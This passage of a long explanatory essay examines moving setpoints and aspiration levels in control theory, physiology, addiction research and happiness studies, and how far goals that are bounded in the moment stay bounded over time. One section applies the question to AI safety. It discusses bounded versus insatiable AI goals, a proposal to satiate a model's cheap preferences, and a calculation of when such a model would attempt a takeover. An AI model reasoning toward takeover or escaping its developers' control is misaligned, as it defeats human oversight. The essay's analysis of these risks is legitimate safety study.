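# Drifting reference levels: when a bounded goal becomes open-ended

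## What is a reference level, and what makes a goal bounded?

A reference level is the value of some quantity that a system acts to reach or hold. A thermostat's reference level is the temperature set on its dial. A body has many, including levels for blood sugar, salt and warmth, and a person who wants "a decent income" has one too, even if it isn't an exact figure. A goal of this kind is bounded because the system aims for enough of something rather than as much as possible. This distinction is easy to state when the level is fixed, but harder when it moves, especially if it rises after each success.

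Suppose a program manages a warehouse's stock with a target of 100 units. Each evening it counts the units on the shelves and orders enough to reach the target, so it orders eight if it counts 92 and none if it counts 100 or more. Whenever the count reaches the target, the program also raises the target by three units. The target is 103 after one success, 400 after a hundred, and 3,100 after a thousand. The program never tries to get as many units as it can on any single evening, but given enough successful evenings, it will fill all the storage space its owner can rent.

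The 100 units are the reference level, which engineers and physiologists usually call a setpoint. The eight missing units are the error, the difference between the reference level and the present state. Ordering eight units because eight are missing is feedback correction, in which a system measures an error and acts to reduce it.

The better a system controls what it measures, the more exactly its reference level determines the outcome. Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, work through the simplest feedback loop, in which the action is proportional to the error. If nothing disturbs the loop, the measured quantity settles at $G/(1+G)$ times the reference level, where $G$, the loop gain, is how strongly the system's output acts back on what it measures. With a reference level of 100, the loop settles at 90 if the gain is 9 and at 99 if the gain is 99. If the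 reference level drifts, a poor controller may lag well behind a drift that a good one would follow closely.

The psychological counterpart of a setpoint is the aspiration level, the outcome a decision-maker counts as good enough. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon used the example of a man selling a house who regards 15,000 dollars as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory. A rational seller would still prefer 25,000 dollars to 16,000, but Simon gave reasons for treating both as simply satisfactory. One reason was that offers often come one at a time, and the seller must take or refuse each before he sees the next. Another was that, if each extra dollar adds much less satisfaction than the one before, dividing prices into satisfactory and unsatisfactory may be a close enough approximation to what the seller wants. Simon also argued that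 looking for a good option can take far less computation than looking for the best. He estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allows about $10^{24}$ legal variations, and that a player who looks only for a clearly winning line could examine fewer than 100.

An agent that stops searching once an option meets its aspiration level is a satisficer. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes a learning program that takes the action with the best average payoff if at least one action's average exceeds the aspiration level, and otherwise picks an action at random. A maximizer always prefers more of some quantity, however much it has. Unlike an aspiration level, a setpoint can be missed in both directions. A thermostat responds to a room that is too warm or too cold, but a seller has nothing to correct when an offer of 25,000 dollars exceeds the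 aspiration level.

In physiology, homeostasis is the maintenance and defence of vital variables, such as blood pressure, within a range in which the body works well. Ramsay and Woods (2014), in *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation*, point out that Walter Cannon, the physiologist who coined the word, deliberately chose the Greek prefix for "similar" over the one for "same". Many writers nevertheless take homeostasis to require a fixed setpoint.

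Allostasis is regulation that changes the levels it defends in anticipation of need. In very stressful surroundings, a person's body may defend a higher blood pressure than it would elsewhere. Anticipation can also prevent errors. *Allostasis* (2012) gives the example of an animal that moves to a warmer place before its body cools.

### Bounded at a moment, bounded over time

The reference level at time $t$ is $r_t$. A goal is bounded at a moment if having more than the current $r_t$ adds no value. A goal is bounded over time if there is a fixed number $B$ that $r_t$ never exceeds, however well the agent does. The warehouse program's goal is bounded at every moment but unbounded over time.

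The phrase "however well the agent does" matters because any actual run of the program has a highest target. If the program succeeds fifty times before the owner switches it off, the target ends at 250, but a better or luckier program would pass that. A full warehouse with no room to rent next door would also stop the target from rising, but only by making the agent fail. A goal with a moving reference level is therefore bounded only if there is a limit on the sequence of levels that does not depend on the agent's success.

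A level can rise forever and still stay below a fixed limit. If the program added three units after its first success, one and a half after its second, and half the previous increase after each later one, the target would never pass 106. An anchor, a fixed value toward which a moving reference level is pulled back, can also hold a level down if the pull is strong enough. A ratchet is an updating rule that raises the level after success more readily than it lowers it after failure. With three units up for a success and one unit down for a failure, a program that fails half the time still raises its target by one unit per attempt on average.

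A goal can also stay bounded when its reference level is constantly revised. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes agents whose instruction is a set of acceptable totals, for example ten pieces of fruit at no more than a euro each. Such an agent works out a new aspiration after every step, so after buying four pieces, it needs six more. The procedure guarantees that the expected totals for the whole task fall inside the set that the user specified at the start, so meeting one aspiration does not free the agent from the original instruction.

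### How a level comes to move

Sometimes someone outside the system changes the reference level. A caretaker programs the heating to run cooler at night, or a warehouse owner raises the stock target every December. Whether the level has a limit then depends on the schedule, not on the agent's success, unless the person who writes the schedule raises the target in response to the agent's results.

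A level can also adapt to what the agent experiences. Simon suggested, as what he called a vague principle, that the aspiration level rises when a person finds satisfactory options easily and falls when they are hard to find. He thought upward and downward adjustment were probably asymmetric, but did not say in which direction. The warehouse rule is a crude example. Any limit on a level that adapts this way has to come from the updating rule.

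Finally, the agent may choose the level. In an appendix, Simon assumes that his house seller knows the odds of future offers and sets a new acceptance price each day to maximize the expected sale price. The best price for today equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting. He looks like a satisficer because he takes the first offer above a threshold, but he chose that threshold by maximizing. Powers and colleagues describe a related arrangement in living things, a hierarchy in which higher control systems set the reference levels of lower ones. Even if a level looks fixed within one system, a higher system may be choosing it, and whether the level has a limit depends on the aim that the choice serves.

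Behaviour doesn't directly show whether a reference level has moved. Suppose customers start taking 50 units a day from the warehouse instead of ten. A program with a target of 100 will order five times as much, even though its target is still 100. The algebra of Powers and colleagues gives the same result for any good controller. When an outside disturbance changes, the system's output changes to oppose it, while the reference level stays the same.

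Feelings are also a poor guide to whether a reference level has moved. Hedonic adaptation is the fading of the pleasure or distress that a lasting change first brings. A woman who no longer feels a thrill at last year's pay rise may still consider her salary sufficient. A fading feeling, a rising target and behaviour that escalates for some other reason are separate findings, and inferring one from another requires further argument.

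### Reward, policy, value and discounting

Work on artificial agents mostly uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error against a numerical score. The reward is the score for a single step. A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each action, in each situation. The value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from each situation onward if it follows a given policy. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 usually written $\gamma$, sets how much later rewards count. A reward $n$ steps away counts for $\gamma^n$ times its size, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its size.

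Homeostatic reinforcement learning builds setpoints into the reward. The agent has internal needs, and it earns reward by reducing the drive, a number that measures how far those needs are from their setpoints. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave simulated agents three needs, which they relieved by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and had a setpoint of zero. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 0.75. Each step's reward is the drive before the step minus the drive after it, so the rewards over an episode add up to the starting drive minus the final drive. Since the drive can't fall below zero, no policy can collect more than 0.75.

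That cap holds even when needs grow, because the reward formula subtracts every increase in drive as well as adding every reduction. A moving level can remove the cap if the formula counts only reductions. Suppose the warehouse program's drive is the square of its error, and each success raises the target by three units, creating a new drive of nine. If the formula subtracts the increase, the net reward for each round is zero. If it counts only the reduction, each round adds a reward of nine, and the undiscounted total has no limit. Discounting would make the total finite (at most 900, with one round per step and $\gamma = 0.99$), but the target would still climb. A finite total therefore doesn't prove that the levels stay below a limit.

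### Why an agent with enough might be safer

A maximizer with a badly chosen objective has reason to push that objective to extremes. Dima and colleagues give this as a motive for their design, arguing that maximization invites policies that score high in unintended ways, often through extreme or nonsensical actions. A bounded goal seems to remove the reason to go to extremes, because the agent gains nothing from more resources once it has what it needs. If overshooting counts as an error, as it does for body temperature, the agent also has a reason to stop. And when it has several such goals, extra effort on one that is already satisfied takes effort away from others that are not. Metoyer credits Pihlakas and Pyykkö with proposing that bounded, homeostatic objectives are safer to optimize for such reasons.

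Metoyer's own experiments count against a stronger version of the claim, that a capped reward is not worth gaming. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, for which they earned a separate task reward. When Metoyer added an action that reset the needs to zero, a standard learning algorithm mastered the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without that action. Solving the task would have earned more than the cap on every layout he checked, so the reward did not favour giving up. The learner failed to find the better policy, and its behaviour stayed close to random. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a bounded reward to keep an agent working, but it is weak evidence about whether bounded goals restrain an agent that pursues them competently.

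*Can the AI be satisfied*, an essay on the website of the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes the argument as applied to competent agents. Some preferences are satiable, such as a diver's need for air. The diver will fight for oxygen when it runs short but does not stockpile it for life. The desire for wealth is different, because most people would accept vastly more if it came easily. An agent with both kinds of preference is insatiable overall, so a single open-ended goal among many is enough to keep it going. Doubt can also keep an agent going. An agent that only wants a certain car to be red could use resources without end to make sure the car is red and to defend it against anyone with blue paint.

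The car example applies to a maximizer whose payoff has a ceiling, because such an agent still benefits from each small increase in certainty. It applies less well to a true satisficer. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, an agent with a target of nine paperclips is satisfied once it is 90 percent sure it has made ten, and does not keep counting them. The title points to a different worry, which is whether such an agent would remain a satisficer. *Can we just make it lazy?*, from If Anyone Builds It, raises a version of this worry when it suggests that a lazy mind might find it just as easy to build a harder-working one to do the job.

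All of these objections apply even if the reference level never moves. Drift adds another, because it can make the satiable goals insatiable too, as if the diver needed a little more oxygen after every full breath. This objection applies to proposals now under discussion. For example, *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* recommends that developers find out what a model wants and supply it if doing so takes few resources and seems safe, as long as they don't catch the model undermining their control. It gives the example of a model that would not give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for any gamble with more than a 1 percent chance of 0. If the developers reliably provide that reward, and the model has no other unintended wants, it should attempt a takeover only if it rates its chance of success above roughly 0.99 times its confidence that the reward will continue.

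The author accepts that the scheme would not work for systems vastly more powerful than humanity, or for a model with a hidden ambitious aim. The calculation also treats the reward of 1 as a constant. If each payment raised the amount the model counts as enough, the developers would have to pay more and more, and a threshold they measured one month would no longer be accurate the next.

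## Do the body's setpoints move, and can the movement escalate?

Physiology is a sensible place to look for a level that rises once the system has reached it, because physiologists can push a regulated quantity away from its usual value and measure how the body resists the change. They have good evidence that many of the body's levels move. They have much less evidence that a level keeps rising because the body keeps reaching it, and the best of that evidence comes from rats with access to cocaine.

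The claim that the brain itself moves the body's setpoints comes from Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer, American biologists and social activists. While canvassing in Black neighbourhoods of Cleveland in the 1960s, Sterling noticed how many people came to the door with the sagging face and limp that a stroke can cause. Eyer had gathered figures linking stroke, heart disease and high blood pressure to segregation, unemployment, migration and divorce. Sterling and Eyer suspected that the brain was raising blood pressure because it expected trouble, whereas standard medicine blamed salt and fat. In 1988 they coined the word allostasis for this kind of regulation. Lee (2019), in *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement*, quotes their rule that an organism must "vary all the parameters of its internal milieu" to match the demands of its surroundings.

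Sterling gave the full reasoning in a chapter of *Allostasis, Homeostasis, and the Costs of Physiological Adaptation* (2004), edited by Jay Schulkin. Natural selection favours animals that survive and reproduce, so constancy matters only as far as it helps them do so. Correcting errors after they occur is wasteful, so an efficient brain would use experience to predict what the body will need and adjust blood pressure, blood sugar and hormones beforehand. An unusual reading that a doctor might see as a failure to hold a setpoint would then be a response to a prediction.

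Anticipation is different from a moving reference level, though the two tend to be conflated in the argument for allostasis. When a hungry person sits down to a meal, the sight and smell of food trigger a release of insulin before any sugar from the meal reaches the blood. The early insulin prevents a large rise in blood sugar, so anticipation keeps it near its usual level. In Sterling's other example, anticipation moves blood sugar away from that level. Walter Cannon reported that Harvard football players waiting for a game raised their blood sugar until it spilled into their urine. Only this second example might show a moved reference level, and the evidence is incomplete because a high reading doesn't show that the players' bodies would have resisted a return to normal.

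Critics have asked what the word "allostasis" adds to "homeostasis". Ramsay and Woods report that the physiologist Carpenter regards allostasis as a vague cluster of ideas that homeostasis always included, and that another physiologist, Cabanac, thinks it blurs the understanding of regulation. Cannon had left room for variation in homeostasis, and Hammel and colleagues published a model of temperature control with an adjustable setpoint in 1963, 25 years before Sterling and Eyer proposed allostasis. Sterling grants that if allostasis meant only the fight-or-flight response, people would be right to dismiss it as a fancy word for an old idea, as Dallman did. These complaints are mostly about credit and vocabulary, and nobody in the dispute denies that defended levels can change.

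The vocabulary does cause confusion in the work of the stress researcher Bruce McEwen. In 1993, he and Stellar introduced the term "allostatic load" for the wear on the body from holding a variable away from its earlier level for a long time. Peters and McEwen later described allostasis as a process by which organisms adapt to stressors to maintain homeostasis. Sterling's allostasis is efficient and replaces homeostasis, while McEwen's serves homeostasis and can wear the body out. Day asked why the wear couldn't be called homeostatic load. A report of "allostasis" in a patient may therefore mean that a level has moved, that the patient is under strain, or both.

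### Blood pressure over a day

Sterling's main example is one adult's blood pressure, which Bevan and colleagues recorded every five minutes for 24 hours and published in 1969. Blood pressure is given as two figures in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), the peak at each heartbeat and the trough between beats. The man's pressure stayed near 110/70 for two hours. It fell to 80/50 as he dozed through a lecture, jumped to 150/70 when someone jabbed him with a pin, and fell again once he recognised the prank. It reached 170/90 during sex and fell to about 70/40 in sleep, with one hour as low as 55/30. In the morning it rose almost as high as during sex and stayed high for hours.

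These swings matched what the man was doing, which Sterling takes as a sign of precise control, because a badly tuned controller would overshoot and oscillate, or lag behind. In his account, the brain first estimates how much oxygen the tissues will probably need. Nerves then make the heart pump faster, narrow some blood vessels and widen others, and cause the kidneys to retain salt and water. The body also raises the levels of hormones that have the same effects and lowers the levels of those that oppose them. These changes overpower the local feedback loops that resist a change in pressure. If the demand persists, the loops reset to the new level.

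The 24-hour record can't establish that the reference level itself moves. The pressure might swing because disturbances keep pushing it away from a fixed level. To find the level, an experimenter has to disturb the pressure deliberately and see where the correction starts and stops.

The baroreflex, the fast feedback loop for blood pressure, allows exactly this. Stretch sensors in the aorta and the neck arteries fire more when pressure rises, the brainstem reduces the nerve signals that narrow blood vessels, and pressure falls. Researchers can drive the loop with drugs that raise or lower pressure, or with a collar that applies suction or pressure to the neck. Dampney (2017), in *Resetting of the Baroreflex Control of Sympathetic Vasomotor Activity during Natural Behaviors*, describes the S-shaped curve that fits the results:

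$$Y = A_4 + \frac{A_1}{1 + e^{A_2 (X - A_3)}}$$

$X$ is the blood pressure and $Y$ is the activity of the nerves that narrow the vessels. $A_4$ is the lowest activity the reflex can produce, $A_1$ is how far the activity can rise above that, and $A_2$ helps set how steep the curve is. $A_3$ is the pressure at the middle of the curve, where the reflex responds most strongly. If $A_3$ rises, the reflex works around a higher pressure.

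The collar experiments showed that this reflex keeps working during exercise. Until about 1980, most physiologists had believed that exercise switched it off or overrode it, because pressure, heart rate and nerve activity all rise together. In the experiments, exercise moved the whole curve up and to the right, further when the exercise was harder, without changing its maximum steepness. In rats, the stress of an air jet also moved the curve to higher pressures and made it steeper. Sleep moved it down and to the left in both rats and people. Dampney concludes that the reflex keeps regulating pressure around whatever level suits the activity. This evidence supports a moving reference level better than Sterling's own picture of an overpowered loop does.

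A good part of the resetting is predictive and comes with the intention to move, as Sterling would expect, and some of it is a reaction to work already under way. Ogoh and colleagues had volunteers hold a steady muscle contraction while a device vibrated a tendon, which changes how strong a command the brain must send to get the same force. They attributed about half of the resetting to this command. Signals from the working muscles also move the curve.

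### When the pressure stays high

The curve returns to its earlier position after a run or a night's sleep. Sustained hypertension is more worrying because the reference level might keep rising as blood pressure rises.

McCubbin, recording from nerves, found that the baroreflex adapts to the higher pressure of chronic kidney-related hypertension and then helps maintain it. In dogs whose pressure had only just risen, resetting began early but lagged behind the rise. *Linear and nonlinear identification of the carotid sinus baroreflex* reports that resetting requires at least about 20 minutes of exposure. It also reports that raising the pressure at the sensors on one side of the neck can reset the reflex from the other side, so part of the change must happen in the brain. In rats, resetting takes about two days to complete. By then, according to Vasquez (2016) in *The Origin and Advancement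 of Cardiovascular Physiology in Brazil*, the pressure at which the sensors start to respond has risen as much as the blood pressure. The reflex also becomes about 30 percent less sensitive by 48 hours, and Irigoyen and Krieger (1998) report a similar loss three months later in *Baroreflex control of sympathetic activity in experimental hypertension*.

After the reflex that controls blood pressure resets to a higher level, it still resists a further rise. Trindade, Moreira and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence that blood pressure remains under the control of arterial baroreceptors*, narrowed the artery to one kidney in rats and removed the other kidney. Two months later, the rats' mean pressure was 170 mmHg, compared with 121 in normal rats. When the experimenters cut the nerves from the pressure sensors, pressure rose within hours to 203 in the hypertensive rats and 163 in the normal ones,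 so the sensors had been holding pressure down in both groups. Electrically stimulating the sensor nerves on both sides lowered pressure by 50 mmHg in the hypertensive rats and by 30 in the normal ones.

This shows only that the goal is bounded at any given moment. The warehouse program also orders nothing beyond its current target, but its target still climbs. Whether blood pressure could climb in the same way depends on how the sensors reset when an already high pressure rises again.

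Xie, McDowell and colleagues (1991), in *Rapid Baroreceptor Resetting in Chronic Hypertension*, tested this in anaesthetised rabbits by isolating a stretch of neck artery and controlling the pressure inside it. Hypertensive rabbits began with a sensor threshold of 78 mmHg, compared with 55 in normal ones. Holding the pressure 30 mmHg above its usual level for ten to fifteen minutes raised the threshold by about 12 mmHg (39 percent of the increase) in normal rabbits, but by only about 4 mmHg (14 percent) in hypertensive ones. A drop of 30 mmHg lowered the threshold by roughly 10 mmHg in both groups. In the hypertensive rabbits, the threshold therefore moved down more readily than up, which is the reverse of a ratchet. The test covered only minutes, and resetting over days could differ.

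The setpoint can also move back quickly. Moreira, Ida and Krieger (1990), in *Reversibility of baroreceptor hyposensitivity during reversal of hypertension*, removed the clip from the kidney artery of rats that had been hypertensive for two months. Within two minutes, pressure fell from 171 to 134 mmHg and the sensor threshold reversed about 60 percent of its shift. The threshold stayed at about that point for the next two hours, while sensitivity returned to normal. *Emotional Stress and Cardiovascular Complications in Animal Models* reports that after a milder disturbance, being held in a restraining tube, rats' pressure is back to normal in 30 minutes and the reflex in 60.

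 The delay may be useful, the same review suggests, because it prevents an abrupt fall in pressure during recovery.

In most of these animals, an operation on the kidney raised the pressure and the reflex then shifted to match. A level that only follows the prevailing pressure can't explain why the pressure went up. Guyton and colleagues argued that the kidneys set long-term pressure and the reflex only smooths out brief changes. Part of their evidence, as *Arterial Baroreceptor Reflex Counteracts Long-Term Blood Pressure Increase in the Rat Model* recounts, is that animals without working pressure sensors return to normal average pressure within days. *In silico trial of baroreflex activation therapy* points to evidence against this view, which is that implanted devices that stimulate the reflex electrically lower patients' blood pressure for long periods. *A computational analysis of the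 long-term regulation of arterial pressure* adds a third possibility, a model in which stiffening arteries alone shift the reflex and raise the pressure, with no prediction by the brain.

The evidence that social strain raises the level is mixed. Lee notes that about 95 percent of people with hypertension have no identifiable local cause, which is consistent with Sterling and Eyer's explanation but doesn't confirm it. *Autonomic mechanisms underpinning the stress response in borderline hypertensive rats* reviews experiments on rats with a tendency to hypertension. Five weeks of tail shocks reset the reflex upwards, and eleven weeks brought on hypertension, but six weeks of social stress did not bring it on in two other studies.

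### Fever and overheating

Body temperature makes it easier to tell a moved reference level from failed control. Suppose two people are at 39 °C, one with an infection and one who has been working in a hot room. The worker's temperature is above his reference level, so he sweats, more blood flows to his skin, and he looks for shade. The patient's fever is still rising because the infection has raised his reference level above 39 °C, so he shivers, the vessels in his skin narrow, and he asks for another blanket. When the infection passes and the level drops, he feels too hot and starts to sweat.

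Ramsay and Woods take the general rule from Gordon, who calls the worker's change "forced" and the patient's "regulated". If the body's responses oppose a change, something has forced the variable away from its level, but if they promote the change, the level itself has moved. The rule only works if the responses can be seen or measured, and it works best when they all push the same way.

The level a body defends can fall as well as rise. Mrosovsky collected examples in his 1990 book *Rheostasis*, a word he used for any change in the level around which regulation occurs. Some animals build up and defend extra fat before they migrate or hibernate. A jungle fowl hen sitting on her eggs defends a weight that falls day by day. She eats little and loses weight for about three weeks, even with food beside the nest. If experimenters take the food away for several days, she loses more than usual.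 When they return it, she eats until her weight is back on its usual downward curve, rather than trying to regain the weight she had when she started to sit.

These changes follow a season, an infection or a clutch of eggs, which makes them more like the caretaker's heating schedule than the warehouse rule. Reaching yesterday's level doesn't cause the hen's level to fall, and the migrating bird stops fattening while it can still fly.

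### Is there a setpoint at all?

Sterling is wary of describing even fever as a shifted setpoint, and many physiologists now doubt that the body has anything like a thermostat's dial. In 2001 the international Commission for Thermal Physiology stated that there is obviously no explicit central reference signal for temperature. Ramsay and Woods give one reason for doubt. Carlisle and Ingram changed the temperatures of the spinal cord and the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, in opposite directions. The animals produced warming and cooling responses at the same time, which a single controller with a single setpoint should prevent. On the current view, shivering, sweating and the narrowing of skin vessels each have their own sensors and threshold, and body temperature settles where the effects of these responses balance with heat gained from and lost to the surroundings.

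Body weight can stay stable without a setpoint, at what theorists call a settling point, where the energy a person uses equals the energy he eats. Suppose a man uses 30 kilocalories a day for each kilogram he weighs, and always eats 2,100. His weight will settle at 70 kilograms. If illness brings him down to 65, he'll drift back to 70 afterwards, although nothing in him represents that number. If he starts eating 2,400 a day, he'll settle at 80. A return to an old weight is therefore weak evidence of a setpoint, and a lasting rise is weak evidence that a setpoint has moved.

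This simple model can't make the man hungrier after he loses weight, whereas the hen eats more after a fast and stops when she reaches the right point on the curve. Collier's rats also changed the size, number and timing of their meals when he altered their access to food, and kept a stable weight. Such active compensation justifies talk of a reference level, whether it comes from one controller or a dozen independent loops.

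It is sometimes unclear whether a setpoint has moved. Armadillos in air at −5 °C shiver so hard that their core temperature rises as much as 3 °C above normal, and in one experiment it stayed up for the whole three hours of cold. Mercer and Hammel suggested, among other explanations, that the cold had raised the setpoint. Ramsay and Woods think it more likely that sensors near the skin drive heat production while warm sensors in the core oppose it, and that the temperature settles where the two effects balance. Both explanations fit the shivering, so choosing between them would require warming the skin and the core separately and seeing how each affects it.

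### Rats with an hour of cocaine, and rats with six

The strongest biological case of a level that seems to rise with use comes from Ahmed and Koob's 1998 paper *Transition from Moderate to Excessive Drug Intake*. They let rats press a lever for intravenous cocaine, twelve for one hour a day and twelve for six. The one-hour rats took a low and steady amount. By the fifth session, the six-hour rats were taking significantly more than on their first day, and their intake kept rising over 22 sessions. They also took more in the first hour of each session, so the extra time alone doesn't account for the difference.

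Ahmed and Koob then varied the dose. The six-hour rats took more infusions than the one-hour rats at 31.25, 62.5, 125 and 250 micrograms per infusion, an upward shift of the whole dose-response curve. After a month without the drug, escalation resumed and reached a higher level than before. Ahmed and Koob proposed that long access had raised a "hedonic set point", the amount of drug effect the animal acts to maintain.

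Koob and Le Moal built a theory of addiction around this idea and contributed a chapter on it to Schulkin's volume. Cocaine produces a pleasant effect, and the brain counters it with an opposing reaction that outlasts the drug. If the next dose comes before the reaction has faded, the animal starts from a lower point than before. Over weeks, the brain's reward systems become less responsive and its stress systems more active. The animal takes cocaine to get back to normal, but each dose leaves it further from normal. Koob calls the result an allostatic state, which he defines, as quoted by Ramsay and Woods, as a chronic deviation of the regulatory system from its normal operating level.

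There is some direct evidence for the decline. In *Neurobiological evidence for hedonic allostasis associated with escalating cocaine use* (2002), Ahmed, Kenny and colleagues let rats work for weak electrical stimulation of the brain, which rats find rewarding. The smallest current they would work for rose in rats with long access to cocaine as their intake escalated. It did not rise this way in rats with short access. But a duller response to reward is a change in the rat's present state, and the error can grow because the reference level went up, the state went down, or both. The rising threshold therefore supports Koob and Le Moal's account of a worsening baseline, but it does not show that the target itself has moved.

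Keramati and colleagues explicitly modelled a moving setpoint in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (2017). Their simulated rat earns reward by reducing its drive, as Metoyer's agents did. Each cocaine infusion quickly moves an internal state towards its setpoint, which reinforces pressing the lever. Repeated infusions also slowly raise the setpoint, which stays raised for a long time.

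Invented figures show why hours of access could matter so much. Suppose each hour with cocaine raises the setpoint by one unit, and each hour without it lowers the setpoint by a twentieth of a unit until it reaches its original value. A rat with one hour a day gains one unit and could lose up to 1.15 in the other 23 hours, so it starts every session at the original level. A rat with six hours a day gains six units and loses only 0.9 in the other 18 hours, so it starts each day 5.1 units higher than the day before. If a higher setpoint also makes the rat take more cocaine per hour, and more cocaine raises the setpoint faster, the gap between the two rats' setpoints widens further.

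Simulations by Keramati and colleagues reproduced escalation, relapse after a single dose and differences between individual dose-response curves, and new experiments on rats confirmed some of the model's predictions. These results make a rising setpoint a workable explanation, but they don't rule out other reasons why animals take more. In this model the drug raises the setpoint, and a rat can reach its target only by taking the drug, so the original experiment can't separate the effect of reaching the target from the effect of exposure to the drug.

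### What else could make the rats take more?

Tolerance is the most obvious rival. If cocaine has less effect after weeks of use, a rat needs more of it to reach the same effect, and its target need not have changed. A short calculation shows how hard this is to tell apart from a raised setpoint. Suppose a rat presses the lever whenever the cocaine in its body falls to an amount $S$. Each infusion adds a dose $d$, and the body clears half of what it holds in a time $h$. The time between infusions is then

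$$T = h \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{d}{S}\right)$$

When the dose equals $S$, the rat presses the lever once every half-life. If $S$ doubles with the dose unchanged, it presses every 0.58 half-lives, about 71 percent more often. $S$ would double if the rat wanted twice the effect or if each unit of cocaine had half its former effect. Both changes would produce identical lever presses, with more infusions at every dose, so an upward shift of the curve over the doses that Ahmed and Koob tested isn't enough to distinguish between them.

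Measurements inside the brain could help, but the results conflict. Cocaine acts largely by raising dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward. Ahmed and colleagues reported in 2003 that escalation does not depend on a change in how much cocaine raises dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to reward. Calipari, Ferris and Jones reported in 2014 that extended access produces tolerance to cocaine's dopamine-raising effect. If the 2014 result is more accurate, at least part of the escalation makes up for a weaker drug effect, and the target may have risen less than the lever presses suggest.

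Changes in drug kinetics, the speed at which the body absorbs and clears a drug, could also raise intake. If the rats came to clear cocaine faster, $h$ would shrink and they would press more often with the same target. The dose-response data are more useful here, because halving $h$ doubles the number of infusions at every dose, while the effect of doubling $S$ depends on the dose. Doubling $S$ raises the number by 89 percent when the dose is a quarter of the original $S$, but by only 46 percent when the dose is four times the original $S$. An experimenter with precise enough counts could tell the two changes apart, though real rats are less regular than this formula.

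Sensitization could explain escalation without a rising setpoint. Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated use makes the brain respond more strongly to a drug and its cues, so that an addict wants the drug more without enjoying it more. A sensitized rat might press harder and sooner because the lever has become more attractive, without trying to hold any particular drug level. A good test would be to infuse extra cocaine without a lever press. A rat that is holding a level should then take about that much less, and an escalated rat should do so around a higher level than before.

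The upward shift and the heavy early intake make a raised level plausible, and in the model a raised level is enough to produce escalation. Tolerance probably contributes as well. Intake climbed over the experiment's 22 sessions, but that is too few to show that it had no limit.

### Why most levels stop

Elsewhere in the body, a level that rose after every success would soon cause problems. Sterling writes that the skeletal muscles together use about 1.2 litres of blood a minute at rest and about 22 at peak effort. The heart can't supply all of that by pumping harder, so the body also diverts blood from the kidneys and gut, whose shares each fall from about 20 percent of the heart's output to about 1 percent. They can tolerate this for a short time, but a body that permanently maintained the muscles' peak supply would damage its other organs. A body with enough spare capacity to supply them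 all at once would need a bigger heart, bigger lungs and more food.

Vihinen (2022) concludes more broadly, in *Generic model for biological regulation*, that natural selection puts no pressure on a biological process to do more than is sufficient. What counts as sufficient can shift when conditions change, and the system then settles into the new range. This is too simple as a rule about evolution, because a rival's improvement can change what an animal needs to survive. But it fits how a fever subsides and how blood pressure rises again in the morning after falling during sleep.

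Some levels can move very little. The brain tolerates only small changes in its oxygen, sugar, temperature and salt balance. *Bridging physiology and psychology* (Kamel-ElSayed, Waly and Mohiyeddini, 2026) argues that expectation and belief have little effect on variables such as blood acidity, which local chemistry and reflexes keep within a narrow range. The paper finds better evidence that the mind affects stress hormones, inflammation and the nerves that control the heart, but suggests that even this evidence favours changes in the body's general state over changes in fixed setpoints.

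Many of these limits don't apply to cocaine. An infusion acts on the brain's reward system within seconds, no full stomach or tired muscle slows the next one, and the harm may come too late to keep the level from rising. That could be why escalation is so clear with cocaine. It also makes the rats an uncertain guide to wants such as income, whose rewards people have to experience in everyday life before they can get used to them.

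## Do people's aims rise with what they get?

In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell described what is now known as the hedonic treadmill. They thought people get used to each improvement in their lives and end up about as happy as they were before it, much as a person on a treadmill keeps walking but stays in the same place.

People now use the phrase for three different claims: that the pleasure of a gain fades, that people's idea of enough rises, and that they keep striving for more. Writers often combine these claims. For instance, *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* defines the treadmill as a return to a stable level of well-being, then describes people's growing expectations and desires as part of the same process.

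### Does the pleasure fade?

The best-known evidence is a 1978 study in which Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman compared lottery winners with people paralysed in accidents and with a control group. The winners were not significantly happier than the controls, and for decades psychologists cited this as proof that people adapt completely to good fortune.

The study could not show that. The researchers compared 22 winners with other people instead of following the winners over time. Without knowing how happy the winners were before the draw or just after it, they could not tell whether that happiness rose and then faded. The sample was also too small to rule out a sizeable lasting gain. With 22 people in each of two groups, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.6 standard deviations either way (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread).

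Panel studies, which survey the same people year after year, are better suited to this question. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Oswald & Winkelmann (2008)* summarises an early analysis of 198 German winners, which compared those with larger prizes, about 31,500 euros on average, with those who had won about 1,700. After adjustment for age, employment and similar differences, life satisfaction among those with larger prizes was 0.23 points lower six months after the win, 0.20 points lower after eighteen months and 0.35 points higher in the third year. With so few winners, these differences were not statistically significant, but they show the opposite of the early rise and later decline that a treadmill should produce. In *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction*, a later study of German panel data, Oswald and Winkelmann found that wins do raise people's satisfaction with their income, and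 they present their results as overturning Brickman's.

The strongest evidence on money is a Swedish study by Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, published in 2020. *Association Between Lottery Prize Size and Self-reported Health Habits* (Östling, Cesarini and Lindqvist, 2020) uses the same survey to study health and describes the design. In one lottery, people who had already won a place on a television show drew their prizes from a known set, so chance alone decided how much each person won. In another, the researchers matched each big winner with four non-winners of the same age and sex who had bought the same number of tickets. They surveyed these players in 2016, between 5 and 22 years after the draw, and 3,344 replied. The invitation letter did not mention the lottery, so that people would not give the answers they thought were expected of winners.

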